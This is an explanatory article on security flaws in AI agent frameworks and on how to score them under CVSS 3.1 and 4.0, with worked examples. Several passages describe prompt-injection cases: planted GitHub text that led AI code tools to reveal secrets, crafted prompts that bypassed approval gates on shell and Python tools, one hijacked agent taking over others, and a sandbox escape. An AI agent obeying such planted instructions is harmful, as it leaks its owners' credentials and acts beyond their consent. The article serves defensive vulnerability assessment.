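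The weaker sandbox blocked a list of dangerous Python modules. The list left out ctypes, which lets Python call C functions, so code could escape (CVE-2026-2275). Zhang, Li and colleagues found that scanners could not recognise this sort of incomplete list. In a related flaw, CVE-2026-2287, CrewAI did not make sure that Docker was still running. An attacker could exploit both flaws through prompt injection, but only if the developer had allowed the agent to run code.

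CrewAI disputed part of this, saying that the tool checked for Docker at the start of each execution and that the documentation described the fallback. It acknowledged that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and that a silent switch could leave their code less isolated than they thought. A safer design would "fail closed", refusing to run the code until Docker was available again.

The CERT Coordination Center contacted CrewAI on January 5, 2026, and published its notice on March 30, when no complete patch existed. CrewAI first planned to add ctypes to the blocked list and consider failing closed. By May 20 it had removed the whole tool, and it now tells developers to use an outside sandbox service. It also added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 other tools, with a setting that lets an operator allow unsafe paths again.

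Cloudflare's Workers service runs different customers' code on the same machines, in a sandbox meant to keep customers apart. Porat and Tal began with Code Mode, a feature that runs model-written code on Workers, and found that the flaws were in the Workers sandbox itself. In the podcast, Tal says they could read "pretty much" any secret from any customer by sending a worker some JavaScript, which customers do all the time. Cloudflare had fixed the flaws by a June 2026 release, but its policy is not to issue advisories, so they have no public score.

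### Missing access control and insecure defaults

Google's ADK included an assistant to help developers build agents. Callahan reports that the assistant's web interface had no authentication by default and did not appear in ADK's list of applications. The assistant could write files, including Python code that could run once the program imported it. An attacker who reached the interface could therefore run code and take the API keys and cloud credentials available to the program.

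ADK's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud published the same interface there, so a development tool could end up on a public server. The problem might have been minor on a developer's own laptop. Google at first declined to treat the report as a bug. It later made what Callahan describes as a partial fix and paid the bounty, but had issued no CVE by August 6. This account of Google's response comes from press reports based on the researchers' talk, and *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that there is no Google advisory to confirm it.

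PraisonAI had nearly the same flaw because it shipped a server with authentication switched off. Defaults also made several of the other flaws worse. The LangChain flaw could leak environment secrets because the loader read them by default, and the CERT Coordination Center attributes three of the four CrewAI flaws to insecure default settings. Defaults can also protect users. LangGraph's caching is off by default, so its cache flaw exposed only those who had turned caching on. An audit should therefore state whether each flaw exists in a fresh installation or only after the operator changes something.

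### Which classes recur, and which are specific to agents

The same few mistakes turn up in products from different developers:

| Class of flaw | Where auditors found it | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | LangChain, LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework | Model output and saved sessions can carry the attacker's data to the loader |
| Injection into queries or filters | LangGraph, Semantic Kernel | A successful attack also exposes the agent's credentials and history |
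| Unchecked file paths and web addresses | LangChain, CrewAI, Semantic Kernel, Aider | The model may fill in the path or address after reading a stranger's text |
| Weak sandbox | CrewAI, Cloudflare Workers | Running code written by a model is a normal part of the product |
| Missing authentication | Google ADK, PraisonAI | A stranger can start an agent that acts with its owner's permissions |

Unsafe deserialization stands out among these flaws, partly because agents store so much complicated state. But Porat found or helped find most of them, and he was looking for this type, which Cyata's report calls "an obvious target". Code and command injection were more prominent in the broader set of advisories that Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues studied. The ranking of flaw types may therefore depend as much on who was looking as on the frameworks. The published results also lean towards severe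 flaws, since researchers choose which findings to present at conferences.

None of the coding mistakes in the table is new, but Check Point argues that they are more dangerous in an agent framework because of the access and trust an agent has. This seems right for the flaws that let an attacker run code, such as the LangGraph chain. It is less clearly true of a flaw such as the path traversal in LangChain, which would expose much the same files in any web application on the same machine.

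Some attacks do depend on an agent. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan placed instructions in GitHub content that three AI tools would read during normal use: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The tools treated the instructions as trusted context and revealed secrets in their output. Anthropic paid Guan $100 and GitHub paid $500, while Google's payment was undisclosed. When the press reported the findings in April 2026, none of the three had a CVE or a public advisory.

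Rousseau's preview of the Black Hat talk lists other attacks of this kind. An instruction may take effect several turns after the agent reads it, spread from one agent to another, or remain in long-term memory and influence later sessions. A programmer can't stop these attacks by fixing one line of code, because a language model receives instructions and data as text in the same context.

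## How is a CVSS score calculated?

To calculate a CVSS score, someone judges the flaw against a fixed list of metrics and chooses one value for each, such as "no account needed" or "low harm to confidentiality". A published method then turns those values into a number. The vector records the chosen values, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Most of the scores quoted so far use version 3.1, which has a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, uses a lookup table.

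### The eight base metrics of CVSS 3.1

Four metrics describe how hard the attack is, three describe the harm, and Scope describes whether the harm spreads. Each metric value has a numerical weight, except the values for Scope.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
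| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components outside the flawed one's security authority | Unchanged or Changed |
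| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

"Adjacent" means the attacker has to be, for example, on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" usually means the attacker already has access to the machine or gets a user to open a malicious file on it.

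### The equations

The method, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out in full, first combines the three harm ratings into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The next step depends on Scope:

- Scope Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

The four metrics for difficulty give a second number:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

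If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise, the scorer adds the two numbers, caps the result at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place:

- Scope Unchanged: Base score = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
- Scope Changed: Base score = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))

Each additional kind of harm adds less than the one before. With Scope Unchanged, one High rating contributes 3.60 points, a second adds 1.58 and a third adds 0.70. One High rating also contributes slightly more than three Low ratings combined (3.37).

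Because the formula adds harm and ease of attack, either one alone can give a flaw a fairly high score. An attack that needs physical access, unusual conditions, administrator rights and a victim's cooperation still scores 6.0 if it does maximum harm. The easiest possible attack scores 5.3 even if its only effect is a Low loss of confidentiality. With Scope Unchanged, the total cannot exceed 9.76, so only a flaw with Scope Changed can score 10.0.

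CVSS always rounds scores up, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Many programs calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which simple rounding up would turn into 0.4 instead of 0.3. Version 3.1 therefore includes a rounding procedure that uses whole numbers to avoid such errors.

The working group behind CVSS chose constants such as 6.42 and 8.22 to fit its own judgements of severity. It first sorted combinations of metric values into severity bands, using real vulnerabilities as examples. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced that ranking. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination it considered High can score as Medium. A difference of one or two tenths of a point therefore means little, even if the scores fall in different bands.

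### The PraisonAI flaw, worked by hand

The PraisonAI flaw CVE-2026-44338 has a published score of 7.3. PraisonAI ships with an old web server that has authentication off by default. The CVE Program's official record, *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* (2026), gives a version 3.1 vector that GitHub supplied. The first half, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, describes how difficult the attack is, and the second half, S:U/C:L/I:L/A:L, describes its Scope and the harm it could do.

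The first four values follow from how the server works. When launched directly, it accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, so the Attack Vector is Network. The attacker doesn't have to get around any defence, log in or wait for a user to act. The scorer also judged that the harm stays within PraisonAI and is low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

With these values, the calculation is:

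1. ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ = 1 − 0.4746 = 0.5254
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.5254 = 3.37
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. Base score = Roundup(3.37 + 3.89) = Roundup(7.26) = 7.3

Exploitability is already at its maximum, so only the harm ratings and Scope can raise the score. Changing one judgement at a time shows how much each matters:

| Judgement | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
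| As published | 7.3 | High |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account (PR:L) | 6.3 | Medium |
| Harm to confidentiality is High | 8.6 | High |
| The harm spreads to other components, but stays Low (S:C) | 8.3 | High |
| All three kinds of harm are High | 9.8 | Critical |
| All three are High and the harm spreads | 10.0 | Critical |

Every row except the second describes the same missing password check. These rows differ in what the scorer thinks an attacker could do after reaching the agent.

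According to the first PraisonAI advisory, which OSV reproduces, the old server ignores the text of an incoming message and runs the workflow the operator configured, so an outsider can start the agent but can't give it a new task. Low ratings are a cautious choice when the scorer doesn't know what that workflow is allowed to do.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-47393, has a score of 9.8 and concerns the servers that PraisonAI generates for its users. Its advisory, also in OSV, says that these servers run the agents on the attacker's input, with the owner's API keys available to the program. It also says that PraisonAI agents commonly have tools for running Python and shell commands, handling files and making web requests. An attacker who can choose the task for an agent with those tools can do far more damage, which supports the High ratings.

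But the first advisory explicitly covered the generated servers too, so the scores of 7.3 and 9.8 partly apply to the same code. They differ largely because the scorers made different assumptions about the agents behind that code, and neither score would be right for every installation.

### What changed in CVSS 4.0

CVSS version 4.0 has eleven base metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) explains that Attack Vector and Privileges Required keep their values, but the other metrics for difficulty have changed.

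Attack Complexity now covers only defences the attacker must get around, such as randomised memory addresses or a secret key that differs for each target. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers other conditions the attack depends on. For example, the attack may work only if two operations overlap at the right moment, or if the attacker sits on the network path between the victim and a server. The scorer sets AT to None or Present.

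User Interaction now has three values instead of two. It is Passive if the victim does something ordinary, such as viewing a web page that the attacker has altered. It is Active if the victim takes a specific, deliberate step, such as importing a file in a certain way or dismissing a security warning. None still means the attacker needs no help.

The largest change in version 4.0 is in how harm is rated. Version 3.1 has one set of harm ratings and a Scope metric that is either Changed or Unchanged. If a vector has Scope Changed and High confidentiality harm, a reader can't tell whether the secrets were in the flawed program or in another system that the attacker reached through it. Version 4.0 drops Scope, and the scorer rates each kind of harm twice. VC, VI and VA rate harm to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw. SC, SI and SA rate harm to subsequent systems, which are any others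 affected through it.

The scorer has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST defines a system by its function and security policies, and treats a component that serves only one product as part of that product. In its example, a database used only by a smart speaker is part of the vulnerable system. By the same reasoning, a customer database shared by several applications would be a subsequent system if an attacker reached it through a flawed agent.

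#### Scoring by ranked groups

Version 4.0 bases scores on groups of metric combinations instead of a single equation like the one in 3.1. Its base, threat and environmental metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which the working group sorted into 270 groups of similar severity, called MacroVectors. Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and the working group used their answers to rank all 270 from least to most severe. Experts also helped set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical in this ranking, so that the bands would match version 3 as closely as possible. Each group then received a score.

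To find the right group, a calculator places the flaw on five scales:

- How easily the attacker can reach the flaw, from Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction (three levels).
- Whether any special defences or circumstances stand in the way, from Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements (two levels).
- How much harm the vulnerable system suffers, and how much that harm matters to its operator (five levels).
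- How much harm subsequent systems suffer (three levels).
- Whether attackers have used the flaw, or could use published code (three levels).

This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 groups. The most severe vector in a group receives the group's score from the lookup table. For a milder vector, the calculator subtracts a small amount that depends on how far the vector is from the group's most severe vector and how much lower the neighbouring groups' scores are. It then rounds the result to one decimal place.

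The first PraisonAI flaw is at the most severe level for reach, and no special defences or circumstances stand in an attacker's way. It is at the mildest level on both scales of harm because none of its harm ratings is High. By default, the calculator treats the flaw as one that attackers are already using. The lookup table gives this group a score of 6.9. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, lists the same version 4.0 score.

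#### Why scores from the two versions should not be compared

The same judgements about PraisonAI give these results in the two versions:

| Assumed harm | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low in all three respects, within PraisonAI | 7.3 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| High in all three respects, within PraisonAI | 9.8 (Critical) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| High in all three respects, in PraisonAI and other systems | 10.0 (Critical) | 10.0 (Critical) |

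The flaw in the first row drops from High under CVSS 3.1 to Medium under CVSS 4.0, although the flaw is the same. A company that patches every High flaw within a week would patch this one quickly if its scanner showed the 3.1 score, but might leave it for months if the scanner showed the 4.0 score. A list that mixes the two versions could also rank a flaw scored under 3.1 above a more serious one scored under 4.0.

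A fixed correction won't work, since the gap is 0.4 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and zero in the third. A program can't reliably convert the vectors either, because the older ones lack information that the newer version requires. "User Interaction: Required" could mean Passive or Active. High Attack Complexity could refer to a defence or to lucky timing, which the newer version puts in separate metrics. Scope Changed shows that the harm spread, but not how much of it fell on each system. Someone has to reassess the flaw to make those judgements.

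### Threat and environmental metrics

Organisations that use the software can add threat and environmental metrics of their own to the vendor's published vector.

Version 4.0 has one threat metric, Exploit Maturity. "Attacked" means someone has reported attempted or successful attacks, or tools that simplify them exist. "Proof-of-Concept" means code demonstrating the attack is public but no one has reported an attempt. "Unreported" means no such code, tools or attempts are known. If the user leaves the metric blank, the calculator treats it as Attacked, so entering a value can lower the score but never raise it. The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit the first PraisonAI flaw within hours of disclosure, so its value is Attacked and its score stays the same.

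The temporal metrics in version 3.1 multiply the base score by up to three factors. An official patch, for instance, has a factor of 0.95, which lowers the PraisonAI score from 7.3 to 7.0. That adjustment is of little use to an operator who hasn't installed the patch. Version 4.0 removed the patch factor and the factor for how well confirmed a flaw is, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

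The environmental metrics come in two kinds. Modified base metrics let an operator replace any of the vendor's values with one that fits the local installation. Security requirements let the operator rate how much the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to the organisation. In version 4.0, an operator can also record that an attack could injure people, which the calculator treats as worse than High harm.

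FIRST asks people to label version 4.0 scores according to the information behind them:

- CVSS-B uses only the base metrics.
- CVSS-BT adds threat information.
- CVSS-BE adds environmental information.
- CVSS-BTE adds both.

CVSS also has supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack and how hard it is to recover. These appear in the vector but never affect the score.

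### Re-scoring a flaw for an isolated deployment

In CVSS version 4.0, the judgements behind the 9.8 score for PraisonAI's generated servers become a vector with three parts. AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N describes how difficult the attack is, VC:H/VI:H/VA:H describes the harm to the server, and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N describes the harm elsewhere, if no other system is harmed.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* uses the same vector as its main worked example, for a network device that an attacker can take over completely. The results from FIRST's calculator therefore also apply to the PraisonAI server, which has a base score of 9.3. If a firewall keeps outsiders away, the operator can change the Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.7. If people can reach the server only from the machine's own console, the Attack Vector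 becomes Local and the score drops to 8.6.

These reductions are smaller than one might expect. The isolated server is still rated High, even though no one on the internet can connect to it. In its guide, FIRST goes on to combine several changes, and sees no "meaningful drop" in the score until it also adds threat information. In the table below, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

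| Local condition or threat information | Metric changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.3 |
| A firewall blocks access from outside | Attack Vector to Adjacent | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack and blocks it | Attack Complexity to High | 7.7 |
| The system runs only at certain times | Attack Requirements to Present | 7.7 |
| Only administrators can reach the system | Privileges Required to High | 7.3 |
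| Attack code is public, but no one has reported an attack | Exploit Maturity to Proof-of-Concept | 6.4 |

The score does not change in the fourth row because CVSS groups Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements on a scale with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the flaw to the less severe one. A real improvement in security can therefore have no effect on the score.

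The operator can also adjust the score for what is on the machine, setting the three security requirements to Low if it holds only made-up test data. For the first PraisonAI flaw under CVSS 3.1, changing the attack vector from Network to Adjacent lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84 and the score from 7.3 to 6.3. Setting the requirements to Low halves the weight of each kind of harm from 0.22 to 0.11, which lowers impact from 3.37 to 1.89. With both changes, the environmental score is Roundup(1.89 + 2.84) = 4.8.

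A security requirement left blank defaults to Medium in CVSS 3.1 and to High in CVSS 4.0. An operator can therefore raise a 3.1 score by entering High, but entering a requirement in 4.0 can only lower the score or leave it the same.

Modified base metrics can raise the score in either version. An operator whose PraisonAI workflow can run shell commands and read customer records might reasonably change all three harm ratings for the first flaw from Low to High. That would raise the score from 7.3 to 9.8 in version 3.1 and from 6.9 to 9.3 in version 4.0.

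FIRST gives no fixed list of which safeguard justifies which change, so two operators with identical networks may get different scores. It recommends that operators confirm a safeguard works before counting it, and record the reasons for each change. It also suggests starting with threat information, which is often free and easy to automate. Environmental scores take more work because the organisation needs an up-to-date record of its own systems. For an agent, that record would have to include the tools and credentials the agent can use, since the harm ratings depend on them.

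## How do the CVSS metrics fit a flaw in an agent framework?

The CVSS base metrics are harder to apply to an agent framework than to a web server. Developers build the framework into products its authors never see, and an attacker may be able to reach it only through text that a model reads. FIRST's guidance for CVSS 4.0 has no section on agents, so scorers have to reason from its rules for software libraries, browsers and document readers.

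### Attack Vector

In version 4.0, the Attack Vector is Network only if the vulnerable system itself takes in data from a network. It is Local if the attacker has to work on the machine or get a user to open a malicious file.

A library such as LangGraph fits neither description, because it has no position on a network until a developer puts it into a program. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* tells scorers to assume the "reasonable worst-case scenario" for how programs use the library, and to state that assumption where possible. FIRST's example is a library that converts images. Some programs would pass it pictures from strangers without checking them, so a flaw in how the library handles pictures is scored as Network. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the scorer assumes high ones. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 already covered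 libraries.

The worst case a scorer assumes has to be plausible. A web application that lets users filter their own history is an ordinary use of LangGraph, so Network is a fair choice of Attack Vector for LangGraph's SQL injection flaw. A scorer shouldn't assume an application that lets anonymous visitors write directly to the checkpoint database, because that would be an unusual design.

FIRST expects each product that contains the library to get its own score. If the product only handles local files, the Attack Vector becomes Local. If it never calls the faulty function, the score is 0. A team whose LangGraph application lets nobody control the history filter could therefore score the injection at 0. However, a scanner that only compares package versions with advisories will still show the library's score.

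A flaw's base score isn't lowered because the flaw depends on an optional setting, either. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, FIRST tells the scorer to assume that configuration. LangGraph's cache flaw affected only people who had turned the cache on, but the scorer has to assume the cache is on when calculating the base score.

Scorers might disagree about the Attack Vector for a flaw in a coding agent on a laptop, which may accept no incoming connections but still read web pages all day. One might choose Local because the agent runs on the user's own machine, and another might choose Network because the hostile text comes from the internet. FIRST's answer depends on which program receives the data. If a browser downloads a document and a separate word processor opens it, a flaw in the word processor is Local, while a flaw in the browser is Network.

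An agent that fetches a page with its own web tool is like a browser, so the Attack Vector is Network, while an agent that opens a file the user downloaded earlier is like a word processor, so it is Local. The same planted sentence can therefore get either value depending on who fetched it, which is a little odd, but this reading follows FIRST's text most closely. If an agent can do both, the worst case is Network.

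Published scores for flaws in coding agents use both Network and Local as the Attack Vector. OSV's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) concerns a coding agent that started a server without a password on the user's machine, where a website could reach it. Its Attack Vector is Network, and it scores 8.8. RedGem's *Tool Execution Without Authorization via Piped Stdin in Kiro CLI* (2026) concerns an Amazon agent that ran tools without approval after receiving crafted input on the same machine. Its Attack Vector is Local, and it scores 7.8. The two version 3.1 vectors are otherwise identical, so the Attack Vector accounts for the entire one-point difference. The GitHub Advisory Database (2025) lists Network for a sandbox flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which also runs on the user's machine.

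The choice between a Network and a Local attack vector matters less in CVSS 4.0. A flaw that requires passive user interaction and has High impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 8.7 with Network and 8.5 with Local.

### Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements

A model may follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next four times. Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the attack more complex as CVSS defines it.

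If a model obeys planted instructions only some of the time, Attack Requirements: Present is the better value in CVSS version 4.0. FIRST says this metric covers conditions under which an attack "may succeed only occasionally". Its example is a race condition, where the attacker may have to try several times against the same target, and a model that obeys one time in five is similar. Someone could argue that Attack Complexity should be High instead, because developers train models to resist planted instructions and the attacker has to defeat that defence. But FIRST says that Attack Complexity has nothing to do with the number of attempts, and that an attack will "always fail" if the attacker does nothing about the defences this metric covers. That doesn't describe a model that sometimes obeys. Someone could also argue that neither metric should change because the attacker only has to try again,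 but FIRST's race condition example also involves repeated attempts.

Attack complexity would be High if the framework had a built-in filter that stopped every planted instruction unless the attacker bypassed it. A filter that the operator adds doesn't change the base score, because that score describes what FIRST calls an "unmitigated environment". The operator can record the added filter in the environmental metrics.

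When the flaw is in a framework, there is a good argument for scoring Attack Requirements as None. The framework's users choose the model, and under the rule for libraries the scorer could assume one that follows the attacker's instructions nearly every time. None is also right for a flaw that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as the one in CrewAI's old PDF parser, which ran before any text reached the model.

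CVSS 3.1 has no Attack Requirements metric, so an unreliable model is a reason to rate Attack Complexity as High, which lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.1. In version 4.0, setting Attack Requirements to Present lowers the equivalent score only from 9.3 to 9.2.

### Privileges Required

Privileges Required is None for an attacker who hasn't logged in, Low for one with an ordinary user's access and High for one with something like an administrator's control. A coding agent may read comments on a public GitHub project, which anyone with a free account can post. The specification can be read as scoring an attacker who uses such an account as either None or Low. FIRST says that how the attacker got an account, for instance through a free trial, is outside the metric, which suggests that a free account still counts as Low. But FIRST also says that accounts people can create for themselves generally don't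 count if attackers can grant themselves the privileges during the attack.

FIRST's more general instruction is to judge the difficulty of an attack relative to the vulnerable system, which is enough to decide the value in most cases. If the flaw is in an agent on a developer's laptop, a GitHub account gives the commenter no access to that agent. The commenter is in the same position as the owner of any web page the agent might read, so the value is None.

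Privileges Required is harder to score when the code-hosting platform runs the agent itself, because the attacker's account and the agent then belong to the same service. If anyone can sign up, None still seems the better value. If only project members can comment, or if the planted text has to be in a company's internal wiki, the value should be Low.

Aonan Guan's attacks through GitHub content might have set a precedent, but they had no CVE, and therefore no official CVSS vector, when the press reported them.

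A scorer also has to distinguish the attacker's privileges from the agent's. If an agent holds an administrator's password but the attacker has no privileges, Privileges Required is still None. The password only affects how much harm is possible. For a network attack that needs no user interaction and has a High impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, changing Privileges Required from None to Low lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7 in version 4.0 and from 9.8 to 8.8 in version 3.1.

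### User Interaction

This metric concerns people other than the attacker. FIRST defines a user as "an authorized human person", so a model tricked by an attacker doesn't count as a user, even though its role is much like that of an employee who opens a malicious attachment.

User Interaction is Passive when a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a planted instruction, as in Trail of Bits' tests of the Comet browser. Asking questions is the normal way to use an agent, but that doesn't make the rating None. Viewing pages is the normal way to use a browser, and FIRST still rates an attack through an altered website as Passive. Active fits an attack that needs the user to approve a suspicious tool call.

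If an agent reads every incoming email by itself, no one besides the attacker has to take part, so User Interaction is None. Switching the agent on shouldn't make it a "user-initiated process" in the specification's sense, because scorers don't treat attacks on a web server as needing a user just because an administrator once switched the server on.

The choice interacts with Attack Requirements. These are the version 4.0 scores for a network attack that needs no account and does High harm in all three respects, but only to the vulnerable system:

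| | No user needed | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack requirements | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Attack requirements present | 9.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

An unreliable model lowers the score by only 0.1 points when the attacker can act alone, but by one point or more when a user also has to take part. Choosing Passive or Active for User Interaction barely changes the score in either row.

#### Two similar flaws in Strands

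Amazon had to make these judgements twice in August 2026 for Strands Agents, its open-source toolkit for building agents. One of its tools runs shell commands after a human operator approves them. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, reports that a crafted prompt could bypass this approval, for example when the agent read untrusted content. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) reported a similar bypass in a tool that runs Python code.

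OpenCVE's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) reproduces the version 4.0 vector for the shell flaw, which has Active user interaction and a score of 7.5. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) gives a vector for the Python flaw that differs only in having no user interaction and has a score of 9.2.

Under version 3.1 the order is reversed. The shell flaw scores 8.8, and the Python flaw scores 8.1 in *CVE-2026-78379*, an entry by Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, because that vector has High attack complexity. Both version 4.0 vectors have Attack Requirements set to Present, so one would expect both flaws to have High complexity under version 3.1, but the shell flaw has Low. A team that sorts by score would fix the Python tool first under version 4.0 and the shell tool first under version 3.1.

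For the User Interaction metric, Active is hard to defend for the shell flaw, since AWS says the commands could run "without operator approval". Passive would fit if a user had asked the agent to read the planted text. But Strands is a toolkit, and some developers will use it for public chatbots, where an attacker can write to the agent directly. Under the worst-case rule, None is the better value for both flaws.

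### Scope and subsequent systems

An agent may have access to a mailbox, a customer database and a cloud account. If a flaw lets an attacker take over the agent, the scorer has to decide which of these count as subsequent systems in CVSS 4.0, or whether Scope is Changed in CVSS 3.1.

FIRST defines a subsequent system as a system other than the vulnerable one whose security policy the attack violates. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the host computer, the host is a subsequent system. If a malicious PDF lets an attacker damage a user's other files, FIRST counts no subsequent system, because a simple PDF reader has no security policy separate from the operating system's. An SQL injection usually involves no subsequent system either when the application and its database share credentials.

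Those last two examples support a narrow reading for agents. The owner gave the agent permission to use the mailbox and the database, so it crosses no boundary by using them. A contributor to XWiki, an open-source wiki platform, weighs a similar argument in the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*. Some XWiki users already have the right to do anything on the host machine, so one could argue that an attack reaching the host breaks no boundary, but the boundary still applies to users who lack that right.

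The same reply applies to agents. The owner allowed the agent to query the customer database for the company's purposes, so a stranger who makes it run queries violates the database's own rules about who may read it. A shared customer database, the company's mail server and a cloud account should all count when an attacker can act on them through the agent, but a database that serves only the agent should not.

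FIRST tells scorers to count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve, so a scorer shouldn't automatically count everything the agent's credentials might open. In FIRST's example, a flaw in a web server reveals the administrator's password, but the scorer doesn't know whether the attacker can reach any place to log in, so only the loss of confidentiality counts. A password leaked from an agent should be scored the same way. For a leaked cloud service key, the scorer may be justified in counting more impact if they know the key works from anywhere. If an attacker can direct the agent's tools, the scorer doesn't have to guess whether the attacker can reach other systems, because the agent is already connected to them.

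Someone scoring a flaw in a framework doesn't know which tools a developer will add, so they have to assume the reasonable worst case. The published CVSS score of 9.8 for PraisonAI's generated servers doesn't include harm to other systems, although the agents behind those servers commonly have tools that could cause it.

Default permissions can spread harm further than a developer intended. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes research by Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. A prompt injection in one public agent could take over every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, because the default role gave the first agent access to all of them. Agents that do separate jobs under separate rules are subsequent systems by FIRST's definition. Because the permission was the default, a scorer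 could include those agents in the score without assuming an unusually careless operator.

### Scoring a chain of flaws

CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities, but FIRST allows a combined score when one flaw supplies what another needs. The combined score takes its difficulty ratings from the flaw that opens the attack and its harm ratings from the more damaging one. In FIRST's example, these are a remote flaw that lets an attacker run code with little effect and a local flaw that then gives complete control of the machine. FIRST asks the scorer to publish the separate scores beside the combined one and list the flaws it combines.

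The two LangGraph flaws that Porat combined fit this rule well. Scored separately under version 3.1, the SQL injection gets 7.3 and the loader flaw gets 6.8. The loader flaw's score is based on an attacker who has high privileges, which the injection made unnecessary.

If a web application lets ordinary users control the history filter, an attacker with an ordinary account can run code on the server over the network, without help from anyone else. With High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the CVSS 3.1 score is Roundup(2.84 + 5.87) = 8.8. It would be 9.8 if anonymous visitors had the same control. The version 4.0 scores are 8.7 and 9.3.

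Either result is well above both published scores. A team that fixed High flaws quickly and postponed Medium ones would have been safe from this chain, because fixing the injection breaks it. But a team that postponed both would have underestimated its risk by considering each score separately. The chained score applies only while both flaws are present, so the loader's score returns to 6.8 once the December patch is installed.

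A CVE record covers a single vulnerability, so a score for a chain of vulnerabilities usually goes in an advisory or a researcher's report. FIRST also lets analysts name a general type of flaw that would complete a chain. For example, LangGraph's maintainers could have warned that the loader becomes much more dangerous alongside any flaw that lets an outsider supply a checkpoint, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

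### Unchecked tool calls at Amazon, Google and Vercel

In July and August 2026, Amazon, Google and the web-development company Vercel each had flaws with the same basic cause. Their software ran tool calls without properly checking where the calls came from. The flaws' CVSS scores ranged from Medium to Critical.

| Product | What the attacker needs first | Where the harm is High | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
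| Google Agent Development Kit (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to alter the session history | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the framework and in other systems | 9.3 |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (CVE-2026-18830) | A logged-in account | Confidentiality and integrity, in AgentCore only | 8.6 |
| Vercel's packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode (CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651) | Code already running in the sandbox | Confidentiality and integrity, in other systems only | 6.3 each |

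NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) labels Google's figure CVSS-BT rather than a plain base score, because Google included an Exploit Maturity value of Proof-of-Concept. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) lists another flaw in Google's kit with the same base metrics but no Exploit Maturity value, and that flaw scores 10.0. On base metrics alone, the three scores to compare are therefore 10.0, 8.6 and 6.3.

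#### The attacker's starting position

Much of the difference comes from the access the attacker already has. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) says that only an authenticated user could exploit the AgentCore flaw, so the vector sets Privileges Required to Low.

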